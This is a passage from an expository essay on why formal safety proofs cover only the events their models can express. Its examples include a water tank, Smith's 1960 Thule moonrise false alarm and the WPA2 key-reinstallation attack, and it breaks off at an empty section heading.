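# Why worst-case safety proofs leave out events their models cannot express

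## What a worst-case safety proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a computer program, communication protocol or computer-controlled machine can and cannot do. One of its main products is the safety proof, which shows that a system never enters a state its designers have classed as dangerous. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs that were tried, a safety proof covers every run that a mathematical model of the system permits, including the worst, without estimating how likely any run is. But someone has to write the model, and the proof covers only the events that the model can express.

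A water tank shows how such a proof works. The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at anywhere from 0 to 2 litres a second, and the operators do not control the rate. Once a second, a controller reads the level. If the level is 90 litres or more, the controller opens a drain that removes 3 litres a second until the next reading; otherwise it keeps the drain shut. The tank starts with less than 90 litres, and the operators want a guarantee that the level stays below 92 litres.

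### States, traces and bad things

A state variable is a quantity whose value the model tracks over time. The tank has two: the level, which lies between 0 and 100 litres, and the drain, which is open or shut. A state consists of one value for each state variable. The model's vocabulary consists of the state variables, their ranges, and the types of event that can change the variables' values. A trace is one complete course of events, written as a sequence of states, such as 88 litres with the drain shut, then 89.6 litres with it shut, then 91.2 litres with it open, and so on.

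*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives an exact definition of safety in these terms. It treats a property as a set of infinite traces (a run that stops counts as repeating its last state forever), and a program has the property if all of its traces belong to the set. A safety property requires that some specified bad thing never happen, and the bad thing must be irreversible. This means that every trace outside the property has a finite beginning that no trace in the property shares. "The level stays below 92 litres" is a safety property, since nothing the tank does after the level reaches 92 litres can undo the violation. "The tank eventually runs dry" is not, because at every moment the tank may still run dry later. The paper calls requirements of this second kind liveness properties.

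Under their definition, anything can count as bad as long as one can point to the moment it occurs. They also thought it naive to hope for a proof that the definition is right, because good and bad things are "not well-defined concepts".

The uncertainty in the tank comes from the inflow. If the tank holds 88 litres and the drain is shut, the next reading may be anything from 88 to 90, and the model assigns no probabilities to these values. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and a proof about a nondeterministic model must hold for every next state the model permits. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes two ways to interpret such a choice. It is "demonic" if an opponent makes it, which is how outside disturbances are treated, and "angelic" if a designer makes it while looking for a good control signal. The opponent's choices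 must be limited, or no proof would succeed. This limit is the disturbance bound, which is 2 litres a second for the tank.

A model can use probabilities for some uncertainties and the worst case for others, depending on the evidence for each. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drone. Weather records may support a probability distribution for the wind, but the engineers know only that the drone's mass lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. They have no information about which values are likelier, so any distribution over the mass would be invented. Badings and colleagues therefore treat the mass as nondeterministic. They look for a controller that, for every mass in the interval, reaches its goal and avoids obstacles with at least a certain probability over the wind. They do not assume that the wind's distribution is known, but estimate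 it from samples, so the result also carries a confidence level.

### The proof for the tank

The tank has infinitely many traces, so nobody can check them one at a time. The standard solution is to prove an invariant, a condition that holds in every state of every trace. It is enough to check that the condition holds in every starting state and that no permitted step leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. By induction, the condition then holds throughout traces of any length.

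"The level is below 90" is true at the start, but it is not an invariant, because 89.5 litres can become 91.5 by the next reading. "The level is below 92" is an invariant. To prove this, suppose the level x at some reading is below 92, and consider the level t seconds later, where t runs from 0 to 1.

If x is below 90, the drain stays shut. The inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second, so the level is at most x + 2t, which is less than 90 + 2 = 92.

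If x is 90 or more, the drain is open. Water leaves at 3 litres a second and enters at no more than 2, so after t seconds the level is at most x − t, which is below 92 because x is.

In both cases the level is below 92 at the next reading and at every moment in between. The tank started below 90, so it always stays below 92. The argument uses only one fact about the inflow, that it never exceeds 2 litres a second, so the limit holds whether the inflow is steady, comes in bursts, or is controlled by an adversary who times every surge to the worst moment. No limit lower than 92 would hold, because a level just under 90 at one reading, followed by a full second of maximum inflow, ends just under 92.

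The model also assumes that its gauge is exact, its valve opens instantly, and its drain always removes 3 litres a second. *Towards Verification of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Radojicic, Grimm and colleagues, 2017) loosens such assumptions for a similar tank, a stock example in the field, whose level rises by about 1 inch a second when the pump is on and falls by about 2 when it is off. Radojicic and colleagues let both rates vary by a tenth of an inch a second and allowed the sensor at the 10-inch mark to miss that the tank was full. To guard against this fault, they added a second program that switches the controller to a fail-safe mode when the pump has run for more than ten seconds. Their software then tracked all the permitted values at once, and the results showed that the small inaccuracies in the flow rates could cause an error even without the sensor fault. The analysis covered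 only 40 seconds of operation, whereas an invariant has no time limit. Radojicic and colleagues add that one can obviously find and include more uncertainties.

### Why a proof about a larger set carries over to a smaller one

The inlet in the model is less constrained than any real one. Suppose the real inlet's pump follows a timetable, delivers between 0.4 and 1.3 litres a second and shuts off at night. The proof uses none of these facts, so it also covers surges that the pump could never produce. Such a model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real system and usually others too.

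The general theory comes from *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977), which presented it as a unified account of program analysis methods that had seemed unrelated. It starts from a program's concrete semantics, the set of all its possible executions in all possible environments. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* depicts each execution as a curve and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone; the program is safe if no curve enters the zone. No algorithm can compute the full set of curves for every program, so the analyst replaces it with an abstract semantics, a larger set that is simple enough for a computer to represent.

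Call the concrete set C, the abstract set A, and the set of traces that enter the forbidden zone F. The step from one to the other is then elementary:

C ⊆ A and A ∩ F = ∅ together imply C ∩ F = ∅.

A must contain every real execution in C. Then, if no execution in A enters the zone, no real execution does either. Testing examines only a subset of C, so it can miss a bad execution. Bounded model checking explores executions only up to some number of steps, so it can miss errors that occur later.

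The larger set can cause false alarms because it includes states the program never reaches. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* discusses a program that computes 1/(X + 1 − Y), where the divisor is never zero for any values the program reaches. Suppose the analysis keeps only the smallest and largest value of each variable, say 3 to 27 for X and 4 to 32 for Y. These ranges also allow X = 3 with Y = 4, which makes the divisor zero, so the analysis cannot rule out a crash that will never occur. A finer abstraction that keeps some arithmetical relations between X and Y can rule it out, but usually takes more computation. Similarly, if the tank's pump delivers at most 1.3 litres a second, the level never reaches 91.5, but this cannot be proved from a bound of 2 litres a second.

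Cousot calls an abstraction A sound if it covers every case of the concrete semantics C. The concrete semantics is itself a mathematical description of how the program runs, so a mathematician can prove that A includes C. This is soundness relative to a model. That A also covers everything the physical system and its surroundings will do is an empirical claim, which we can call soundness about the world. For the tank, checking soundness relative to the model only requires seeing that the interval from 0.4 to 1.3 lies inside the interval from 0 to 2, while checking soundness about the world requires inspecting the pump.

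The people who build these methods know well that a proof about a model may not hold for the system. Model checking exhaustively examines a model, typically a finite one. Urban (2025), in the lecture slides *Abstract Interpretation*, describes it as sound and complete "with respect to the model". Cousot, in a survey of the theory also titled *Abstract Interpretation*, warns that model checking "may be sound on the model but unsound on the system", and gives the example of a model that is correct for safety properties but wrong for liveness. The phrase "all possible environments" needs some caution too. In his paper on future challenges, Cousot also describes the aim of formal verification as correctness "in all specified environments", which is more exact.

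### Defaults, and why the worst case looks like their cure

Artificial intelligence researchers who represented knowledge as sentences of logic met the problem of unstated facts early on and handled it in nearly the opposite way. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) described what he called the closed-world assumption, which treats a positive fact as false if it cannot be proved from the database. In his airline example, the database lists every flight with the cities it connects, so a clerk who finds no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect them. Without the assumption, even simple questions go unanswered. Reiter imagines four teachers, a, b, c and d, and a table in which only a and b teach student B. If someone asks who does not teach B, ordinary logic yields nobody, because nothing in the table rules out that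 c or d teaches B. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d, as any reader of the table would expect.

Reiter acknowledged that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain, and he judged that most applications warrant this. That seems right for a timetable. The assumption can also produce a contradiction. If a database contains only the statement that P holds of a or of b, neither can be proved individually, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the statement. The later *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter 1981) adds a domain closure assumption, which holds that only the individuals in the database exist.

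John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, encountered this difficulty in reasoning about actions. Someone who wants to cross a river by rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. The next person to read this list of conditions will think of another. McCarthy gave the name "qualification problem" to the impossibility of listing all the preconditions of an action. As a remedy, he proposed a rule of reasoning called circumscription. *Circumscription* describes the rule's conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones and that the objects following from those facts are all the relevant objects. A program might act on such a conjecture immediately or, as a precaution, first look for further facts that would change the plan.

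Over-approximation can remove the need to list everything that might go wrong, but only for things already in the model. A planner who reasons by default concludes that the crossing will succeed because nobody has mentioned a broken oar. A verifier whose model includes the oar lets it break at any moment and checks whether the passengers are still safe. The planner must withdraw the conclusion on learning that the oar is broken. If the verifier of the tank learns that the pump never delivers more than 1.3 litres a second, some traces are removed from the set and the proof still holds. This verifier also doesn't need to list the reasons the inflow might vary, because one number covers worn seals, a neighbour's shower and a stuck valve upstream. For the inflow, then, the list of qualifications that McCarthy could not finish is unnecessary.

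### Three departures from the tank's model

Suppose that a water main bursts and sends 5 litres a second into the tank, just after the controller has read 89 litres and left the drain shut. The level passes 92 in six tenths of a second and reaches 94 by the next reading. The drain then opens, but the level still rises by 2 litres a second, and the tank overflows three seconds later. Every step of the proof remains valid, but its premise about the inflow is false. This kind of departure is an exceeded bound, in which a quantity that the model contains takes a value that the model ruled out. Its consequences depend on the size of the excess. An inflow between 2 and 3 litres a second can push the level past 92, which violates the guarantee, but the tank does not overflow, because the open drain at least keeps pace with the inflow and the level never passes 93.

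Suppose the roof above the tank leaks and rainwater adds half a litre a second to the pump's 1.3. The model doesn't include rain, and whoever wrote it may never have thought of the roof. The proof still covers the rain because it relies only on the total inflow, which is within its bound at 1.8 litres a second. The proof fails to cover an unmodelled cause, meaning an influence with no name in the model, only if the effects fall outside the permitted behaviours. A heavier storm that brought the total inflow to 2.4 would have such an effect. So would leaves that cut the drain's capacity from 3 litres a second to 1, because the level would then rise by up to a litre a second with the drain open and the inflow within its bound.

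Finally, suppose poison gets into the supply. The pump delivers its usual amount, the level reads 88, then 89.2, then 90.4, and the drain opens on time, but the people who drink the water fall ill. The tank's behaviour is still permitted, and the level stays below 92 litres throughout. This is an unregistered harm, one that changes no modelled variable. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of sequences of states, and a state of this tank consists of a level and a drain position. If a clean day and a poisoned day have the same levels and drain positions, they are the same trace, so no safety property stated in these variables can permit the clean day and forbid the poisoned one.

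## The argument that exclusion returns in the choice of variables and bounds

An engineer could account for the burst main by raising the inflow bound, the clogged drain by letting the drain's capacity vary, and the poison by adding a variable for water quality. But there is a general argument that such repairs only change which events the proof leaves out. People on both sides tend to think this argument is stronger than it is.

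### The argument in steps

Let T be the set of all traces that the vocabulary can describe, M the set of traces that the model permits, and P the set of traces that satisfy the safety property. The model covers the behaviour of both the controller and its surroundings. A safety proof shows that M ⊆ P.

A property P is worth proving only if it excludes some trace in T, because a property that contained every trace would hold of any system. Since M ⊆ P, any trace that P excludes is missing from M too. If the model permitted every trace (M = T), we could prove only a property that forbids nothing. In the tank example, one excluded trace has 88 litres at one reading and 95 at the next. The tank model's vocabulary can describe this trace, but the bound on the inflow rules it out.

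A model can exclude events inside the system as well as events in its surroundings. For example, a lift controller must never send the signals to open the doors and run the motor at the same time. The model lets passengers press any buttons in any order, but it assumes that the processor executes the program as written. It therefore excludes the trace in which both signals go out together, although a faulty memory chip could produce that trace.

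Now consider the step from the model to the world. Let w be a real course of events and τ(w) its translation into the vocabulary, which for the tank is a sequence of levels and drain positions. To get from M ⊆ P to the conclusion that nobody comes to harm, one needs two premises:

- **Coverage:** for every w that actually happens, τ(w) is in M.
- **Harm:** for every w that actually happens, if τ(w) is in P, then w contains none of the harm that the proof was meant to rule out.

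If both premises hold, the conclusion follows immediately, because real events translate into M, M lies inside P, and everything in P is harmless. The coverage premise fails when the main bursts, because M contains no trace in which the level climbs from 89 to 94 in a second. It also fails if an earthquake splits the tank, since "the level" then has no value to translate. The harm premise fails when poison enters the supply.

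The proof cannot establish either premise, because M and P are sets of sequences, and w and τ do not appear in the model. The derivation would be just as valid whatever the numbers described.

An engineer might try to prove the premises in a richer model that includes rain, leaves and contaminants, with permitted traces M′ and a fuller safety property P′. Let α be the map that drops the extra variables and leaves only levels and drain positions. The engineer may then be able to prove that α(t) is in M for every t in M′, and that every t in M′ whose α(t) is in P also satisfies P′. These theorems would replace two assumptions about the tank, but they are theorems about M′. Applying them to the world requires that real events, translated into the larger vocabulary, stay inside M′, and that P′ holds only when nobody is harmed. Those are the same two premises again, for a different model. They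 may well be better supported than before, particularly if the richer model is physics, but the last step, from model to world, still has to be supported by evidence.

*Ontological closure* here means excluding events from a proof by the choice of vocabulary and bounds. It resembles Reiter's closed-world assumption, but it applies to whole courses of events and does not appear as an explicit rule of inference.

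### Two things "sound" can mean

The theorem that α(t) is in M for every t in M′ is a case of soundness relative to a model, while the coverage premise is soundness about the world. Engineers call both "sound over-approximation", which makes them easy to confuse. For example, someone proves that M is a sound over-approximation of the plant and concludes that the plant is safe. M ⊆ P is enough for that conclusion if "the plant" means a set of differential equations, but a conclusion about the physical plant also needs the coverage premise, which the proof does not establish.

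An over-approximate model of a system's environment can include many impossible behaviours and still lack a possible one. Even careful wording can obscure this. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) explains that such a model "may include more environment behaviors than are possible", which is easily read as meaning that it includes all the possible ones and some others. The tank's model permits a week of inflow at 2 litres a second, which the pump could never deliver, but omits the burst main. So false alarms, which over-approximation usually produces, are no evidence that a model covers every possible behaviour. An analyst who has spent a month clearing them may feel that the model is far too cautious, and may be right about every influence except an important one that the model omits.

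### Causes need no names

The most important limit on the argument is that the translation τ discards causes. Two courses of events with the same levels and drain positions have the same translation, whatever caused the levels, which is why the tank's proof could cover the rain. The claim that nobody can list everything that might go wrong is therefore not, by itself, an objection to a safety proof.

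Sometimes an engineer can support a bound without listing causes. Suppose the only way into the tank is a pipe, and the pipe contains a steel plate with a hole too small to pass more than 2 litres a second at any pressure the pipe can withstand. Then no burst main, stuck valve or saboteur at the waterworks can push the inflow above 2 litres a second. The engineer can justify the bound by inspecting the plate, which is easier than imagining every upstream accident.

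But the plate limits only the water that comes through the pipe. If the roof leaks, the total inflow also depends on the weather, and the engineer needs to know something about the roof too. The plate also doesn't stop poison, which passes through the hole with the water. The argument is therefore strong when applied to the choice of which quantities matter, how far they can range, and which harms count. It is much weaker as an objection to leaving causes unnamed.

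### The moon over Thule

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave a well-known version of the argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), which he prepared for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He pictured the model between the computer and the world. Logicians and computer scientists have a precise theory of how programs relate to models, he wrote, but "we have no theory" of how models relate to the world. A proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions, the program and its specification, are compatible. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

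One of his examples is a program that factors numbers. Its specification is that, given C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14, and gets back 1 and 14. The programmer then forbids 1 as an answer, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both results satisfy the proved property but not the user's purpose, so they are a simple example of the harm premise failing.

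He uses a refrigerator to illustrate both kinds of failure. A contract might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, but the buyer also assumes that the refrigerator will not eject projectiles when the door opens. Coverage fails when a customer puts a plugged-in toaster inside or tries to run the refrigerator in outer space.

Smith's main example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when a station of the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified official history, confirms the main facts. The station had reached its initial operating status on 1 October, and the moonrise set off alarm level five, then the highest, at the command centre of NORAD, the North American air defence organisation. MacKenzie, in *Mechanizing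 Proof* (2001), explains that the designers had built the radars to detect objects up to 3,000 miles away. The software counted repeated echoes from the moon as sightings of many objects. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the echoes took 2.6 seconds to return and looked on the screens exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles.

The accounts disagree about how dramatic the response was. Time describes a "frantic flap" with bombers poised on runways. Ray reports that NORAD personnel treated the alarm as false because the system produced no predictions of where missiles would land. The former Thule technician Gene McManus, in *BMEWS - 510 Full Days* (1996), writes that staff shut the doors of Cheyenne Mountain for several hours, but Ray says the command centre was then at Ent Air Force Base. Ray's account seems more reliable.

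His history also records, as Smith's account does not, that the Air Force's requirement of November 1957 called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The planners had therefore listed some harmless things that might look like missiles, but not the moon. After the alarm, engineers fitted what McManus calls a "Moon Gater", which shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half so that they ignored the moon's late echoes. Electrical interference from passing vehicles and maintenance equipment then caused more false alarms. After engineers had dealt with those, satellites and their fragments set off others, until a further modification in July 1961.

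Smith himself says that nobody had proved the system correct, so the incident was not a failure of a proof. He argues that even if someone had written a specification and a proof, there would have been no reason to expect them to include the moon. This is plausible, because the people who wrote down meteors would presumably have put meteors into the specification and left out the moon. Still, Smith also grants that attempting a proof forces people to spell out their model. If someone had written down the assumption that "every echo comes from within 3,000 miles", a reviewer might have asked what lay further off. We can't know now whether that would have happened.

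Which premise would have failed depends on the wording of the specification. If it had said that the alarm sounds only when missiles are approaching, proving it would have required a model of everything that returns an echo, and the coverage premise would have failed because of the moon. If it had said that the alarm sounds only when the radar registers a certain pattern, the specification may have held on 5 October 1960, and the harm premise would have failed instead. Smith saw that designers who cannot model the people around a system tend towards the second kind of specification. They specify internal actions, such as raising a line by 3 volts, instead of effects, such as launching a missile only if the attack is real. This makes coverage easier to defend, but the safety argument then depends more on the harm premise.

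### Ladkin's reply

Smith concluded that nobody can be sure a program proved correct will do what its makers intend, because every model ignores some things and so does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, denied that this follows, arguing that leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel has the wrong size and weight, so an engineer has to ask which of its features carry over to the real aircraft. But if Ladkin says that his jacket is red, the statement is no less true for leaving out the pockets, and a formal specification can likewise omit things without being wrong.

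He also used an argument of Bishop Berkeley's against Smith. Locke, on a common reading, held that people perceive only ideas of objects, and Berkeley asked how anyone could then know that the ideas resemble the objects. Similarly, if programmers could reach the world only through models, they could never judge whether a model fits it. They do judge this, so they must have some access to the world itself, and at least sometimes they can describe it directly.

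Ladkin seems right that a proof doesn't fail merely because its model is incomplete. "The inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second" may be literally true of a real tank, even though it leaves out much about the tank's surroundings. But a premise can be true without having been proved, and Ladkin's own analysis allows for this. He divides a computer system into requirements, hardware, and "middleware", which is mostly software. One can prove that middleware meets its specification, but proofs don't apply to hardware, and "requirements are the logical weak point". Where the requirement is purely mathematical, such as finding a greatest common divisor, one can sometimes establish that it is right. For a device that dispenses drugs, or for the missile warning system, he grants that nobody may be able to determine precisely whether the system's function matches what its users intend. He and Smith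 therefore nearly agree about the missile warning system, the case Smith started from.

Ladkin also says that some "boring systems whose specifications contain only safety properties" can do without models. This is reasonable if he meant properties of a program's own outputs, such as the lift's two signals, and the hardware works. But it cannot hold for safety properties in general, because the tank has only a safety property to satisfy and its proof still needs both premises.

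Ladkin's most useful contribution here may be a way to weaken a requirement so that a broken chip cannot violate it. Suppose that a system must satisfy P as long as its chips work. Ladkin replaces P with the requirement that either the hardware has failed or P holds. He insists that this is more than a trick, because if a system that meets the weaker requirement fails to satisfy P, everyone knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. He treats human operators similarly. He specifies how the aircraft behaves if the crew follows its procedures, and treats whether the crew will follow them as a separate question.

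In the notation above, the technique lets the model permit more traces and enlarges the property to match. The original model silently excluded traces with broken chips, whereas the guarantee now includes them as an explicit exception. This is more honest, but people relying on the guarantee still get nothing from it once a chip has failed.

### When nobody can say what the variables are

Seshia and colleagues consider a harder case than hardware failure or pilot error, which can at least be named. They write that for an autonomous car in rush-hour traffic, it "may be impossible even to precisely define" all the variables that need modelling. In the traditional successes of formal verification, such as device drivers and the protocols that keep a processor's copies of data consistent, the boundary between the system and its environment is well defined. Verifiers may not know what the environment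 will do, but they know how to describe it.

Some of the variables are hard to define, which is a worse problem than their number. Seshia and colleagues mention other drivers' intent and driving style among the features that such a car might track. Driving style has no obvious unit or range, unlike a level in litres. Settling the variables would still not be enough, because they expect an over-approximate model to produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful in practice. If the model lets other drivers do anything their vehicles physically can, some of them will hit the car whatever it does. The analyst has to narrow the model to prove anything, and each narrowing is a claim about real drivers that needs its own support.

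In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023), safety engineers at Bosch, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is randomness that a model represents with probabilities. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that the modeller is aware of, such as a parameter measured only roughly. *Ontological* uncertainty concerns the model's vocabulary itself, and they describe it as "complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system".

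Gansch and Adee illustrate this with a universe that contains two planets. If the planets turn out to be lumpy, Newton's laws still hold but a model that treats the planets as points is slightly inaccurate, so the uncertainty is epistemic. If the planets start to move in ways that contradict the model because there is a third planet, the uncertainty is ontological. They admit that the boundary is blurred and suggest surprise as a rough guide for distinguishing the two.

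Surprise does not reveal everything a model leaves out, though. Observers notice the third planet because it disturbs the two they are already watching, but the poison in the tank never changes the level, so someone who watches only the level will never be surprised. Ontological closure also differs from ontological uncertainty, which is people's doubt about what they have missed. Closure is a property of the model and does not depend on how confident those people are. The tank's bound excludes 5 litres a second whether its author forgot the main or considered it and judged a burst impossible.

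### An event called "anything else"

An obvious repair is to add an event called "anything else" to the model's vocabulary, to stand for whatever the modeller did not foresee. How well this works depends on what effects the event can have in the model.

Suppose the event can change the tank from any state to any other at any moment, for example from 88 litres with the drain shut to 100 litres with the drain shut. The model then permits every sequence of states, so M = T, and by the first step of the argument we cannot use it to prove any useful limit on the level. Yet the event is still too narrow to include poison, because it can change only the level and the drain.

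Some proofs survive if the guarantee explicitly mentions the event. Suppose that "anything else" can set the level to any value but leaves the drain and the controller working. The controller opens the drain within a second of the event. The level then falls by at least 1 litre a second, so even a full tank is below 92 litres within ten seconds of the event. One can therefore prove that the level is below 92 litres whenever nothing unforeseen has happened in the last ten seconds. This is Ladkin's device again, with "something unforeseen has just happened" in place of "the hardware has failed". The guarantee of recovery is useful, but it holds only if the event doesn't affect the drain, and it offers no protection during the event.

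The alternative is to limit the event's effect. Suppose "anything else" can add at most 1 litre a second to the ordinary inflow. The total inflow is then at most 3 litres a second, and the level provably stays below 93, whatever the cause. But to state this limit, the modeller had to choose a quantity, the inflow, and a number. Despite the label "anything else", this is an ordinary disturbance bound that covers only extra inflow. It excludes leaves in the drain, which reduce the outflow.

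Gansch and Adee face the same requirement when they work with probabilities. In their example, a car's camera system recognises only cars and pedestrians, so they add an "unknown" type of object to the analysis and then have to give it numbers. Cars get a probability of 0.6, pedestrians 0.3 and unknown objects 0.1. Given an unknown object, the system reports nothing with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.2 the outcome is "car/pedestrian", which represents the analysts' doubt about how the system will classify the object. (The row adds up to only 0.9, apparently by mistake.) The figures are illustrative, and the placeholder reminds engineers that their list of objects is incomplete. Still, each figure for the unknown type is a claim about how often objects that nobody has described will turn up, or about how a camera will respond to them. The type also covers only objects, so it leaves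 out problems such as dirt on the lens.

### Formal models of unawareness

Economists have asked a related question about people: can a model represent someone who has never thought of a possibility? Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the usual kind of model cannot, given certain assumptions. Such a model has a set S of possible states, and an event is a subset of S. Write K(E) for the set of states in which a person knows that E has occurred, U(E) for those in which the person is unaware of E, and ¬ for "all the other states". The assumptions are these:

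- **Plausibility:** someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it. So U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- **KU introspection:** nobody knows that they are unaware of E. So K(U(E)) = ∅.
- **AU introspection:** someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it. So U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
- **Necessitation:** everyone always knows that some state in S is the case. So K(S) = S.

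Together they imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

Suppose an engineer is unaware of the main. By AU introspection, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it. By plausibility, she therefore does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of the main. But by KU introspection, "she does not know that she is unaware of the main" is true in every state, so it is the same event as S. By necessitation she knows S, which contradicts the earlier step.

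Dropping necessitation does not help much, because the first part of the chain still gives U(E) ⊆ ¬K(S). Every event implies S, so if people know whatever follows from what they know, someone who does not know S knows nothing. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper conclude in a later version of *Interactive Unawareness* that, in such models, a person who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything. Allowing an unconstrained "anything else" had a similar effect, since it left no safety guarantee, although the theorem is about what people know and not directly about safety proofs.

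The theorem's significance is also in dispute. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that it does not show that standard models cannot represent unawareness. They distinguish three notions of awareness and find no reason to think that standard models fail for more than one of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, rejects necessitation in its usual form and revises it so that people can be unaware of some things and not others. Necessitation does look like the assumption to question, because in a standard model "the main has burst or it has not" and "it is raining or it is not" are the same event, S. Someone who knows one therefore knows the other, even if she has never heard of the main. The exclusion argument would stand even if the critics were right on every point.

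*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead replaces the single set of states with many, each with its own vocabulary, ordered from poorer to richer. In a set of states whose vocabulary lacks the main, neither "the main has burst" nor its negation has a meaning. The negation of an event therefore no longer includes all the other states, and the chain of inclusions fails. In this model, several people can be unaware of different things and reason about what the others are unaware of, while strong assumptions about knowledge still hold. A safety reviewer could use it to describe consistently a colleague who has never thought about the roof. But whoever builds the model also writes its richest vocabulary, and the model does not help them find what that vocabulary lacks.

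In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published a theory of decision-making called "reverse Bayesianism", in which someone who discovers a new possibility keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones. If a pump fault seemed twice as likely as a valve fault before the engineer learned that the main could burst, it still does afterwards. The rule does not fix how much probability the burst main should receive. In a 2017 paper they let a decision-maker anticipate such discoveries by giving some weight to outcomes they cannot yet describe. That could make it rational to pay for a larger tank or a second drain. But the weight does not limit what an undescribed outcome can do to the water level, and a worst-case proof needs such a limit.

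## A missing event type: the Wi-Fi security proof and the 2017 key-reinstallation attack

A security protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, for instance so that two devices can agree on a secret key. In a proof about such a protocol, the uncontrolled influence is an attacker. The usual model of this attacker goes back to *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983. The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, replay or forge any message, in any order and as often as they like. But they cannot break the ciphers, so they cannot decrypt a message without the key.

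This worst case is broad, but it covers only what an attacker can do with messages. Nobody has to list the tricks an attacker might try, just as nobody had to list the reasons the tank's inflow might vary. A lost packet, a faulty router and a hostile intelligence agency are all special cases of the same opponent. But the modeller decides how a device responds to a message and what counts as a breach.

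### The handshake and its proof

The WPA2 protocol protected most Wi-Fi connections in 2020, when *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) examined it. Its core is the four-way handshake, which comes from 802.11i, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard. A client (say, a laptop) and an access point start with a shared secret, which may come from the Wi-Fi password. The access point sends a random number. The client picks another, combines both numbers with the secret to derive a session key, and sends its number back. The access point derives the same key and sends a third message, which carries a key for broadcasts to all clients. The client installs both keys and confirms this in a fourth message, and the access point then installs the session key.

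In the standard, deriving a key and installing it are separate steps. A device has the key once it derives it, but can encrypt with it only after installing it.

He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, formally proved that the handshake was correct. They used Protocol Composition Logic, a method for proving each part of a protocol separately and then showing that the parts work together. Their results included authentication, meaning that each device really is running the protocol with the other, and the secrecy of the session key. They also claimed that the proof held for a variety of failure recovery strategies, which are ways to continue after a step fails.

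### A key installed twice

Wireless messages often get lost, so an access point that receives no fourth message sends the third one again. A client that had already received the third message would then install the same session key again. Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that an attacker can deliberately cause this, and that each installation resets a counter that the encryption depends on.

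The counter numbers the packets that the client encrypts. In simplified form, the cipher uses the session key and the packet's number to produce a string of random-looking bits, s. It combines s with the message m to give the ciphertext c = m ⊕ s, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If two messages go out under the same key and number, they share the same s, and anyone who records both can compute

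c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and packet number, combining them cancels out the key, and someone who can guess one message can read the other. A packet number must therefore be a nonce, a number used only once under a given key. WPA2 offers three encryption schemes, and Cremers and colleagues report that a repeated nonce lets an attacker decrypt and replay messages in all of them. In one scheme, the attacker can also forge messages in both directions.

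The attacker doesn't need to learn the session key, and the two devices are still correctly paired. So the properties He and colleagues had proved about the session key still held while an attacker read the traffic. Their model had no event for installing a key and no packet counter that an installation could reset. Like the poison in the tank example, this was an unregistered harm.

In his slides on the 2017 paper, Vanhoef lists two proofs, besides the lack of attacks, as reasons for the earlier confidence in WPA2. One showed that the session key is secret, and the other that the encryption protocol is secure. A proof about this kind of encryption assumes that no packet number is reused with the same key. That depends on when devices install keys, which the handshake proof did not describe.

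Unregistered harm is not the whole story, though. Cremers and colleagues identify three simplifications in the 2005 model, each of which was enough to hide the attack:

- It did not represent the properties of the encryption.
- It included only one counter, for the group key, and assumed that this counter always increases. That is false of some devices that follow the standard.
- It treated each part of the protocol as a straight line of steps, so a client could never go back and repeat one.

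Correcting even two of these would not have revealed the attack. If the model had let clients repeat steps but left out the encryption, a second installation would have appeared harmless because the key would still have been secret. If it had included the encryption and all the counters but not allowed repeated steps, each client would have installed its key once and no counter would have gone back to zero. So both premises from the general argument failed. Real clients did things the model ruled out (coverage), and the property could hold while someone read the traffic (harm).

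### The 2020 proof

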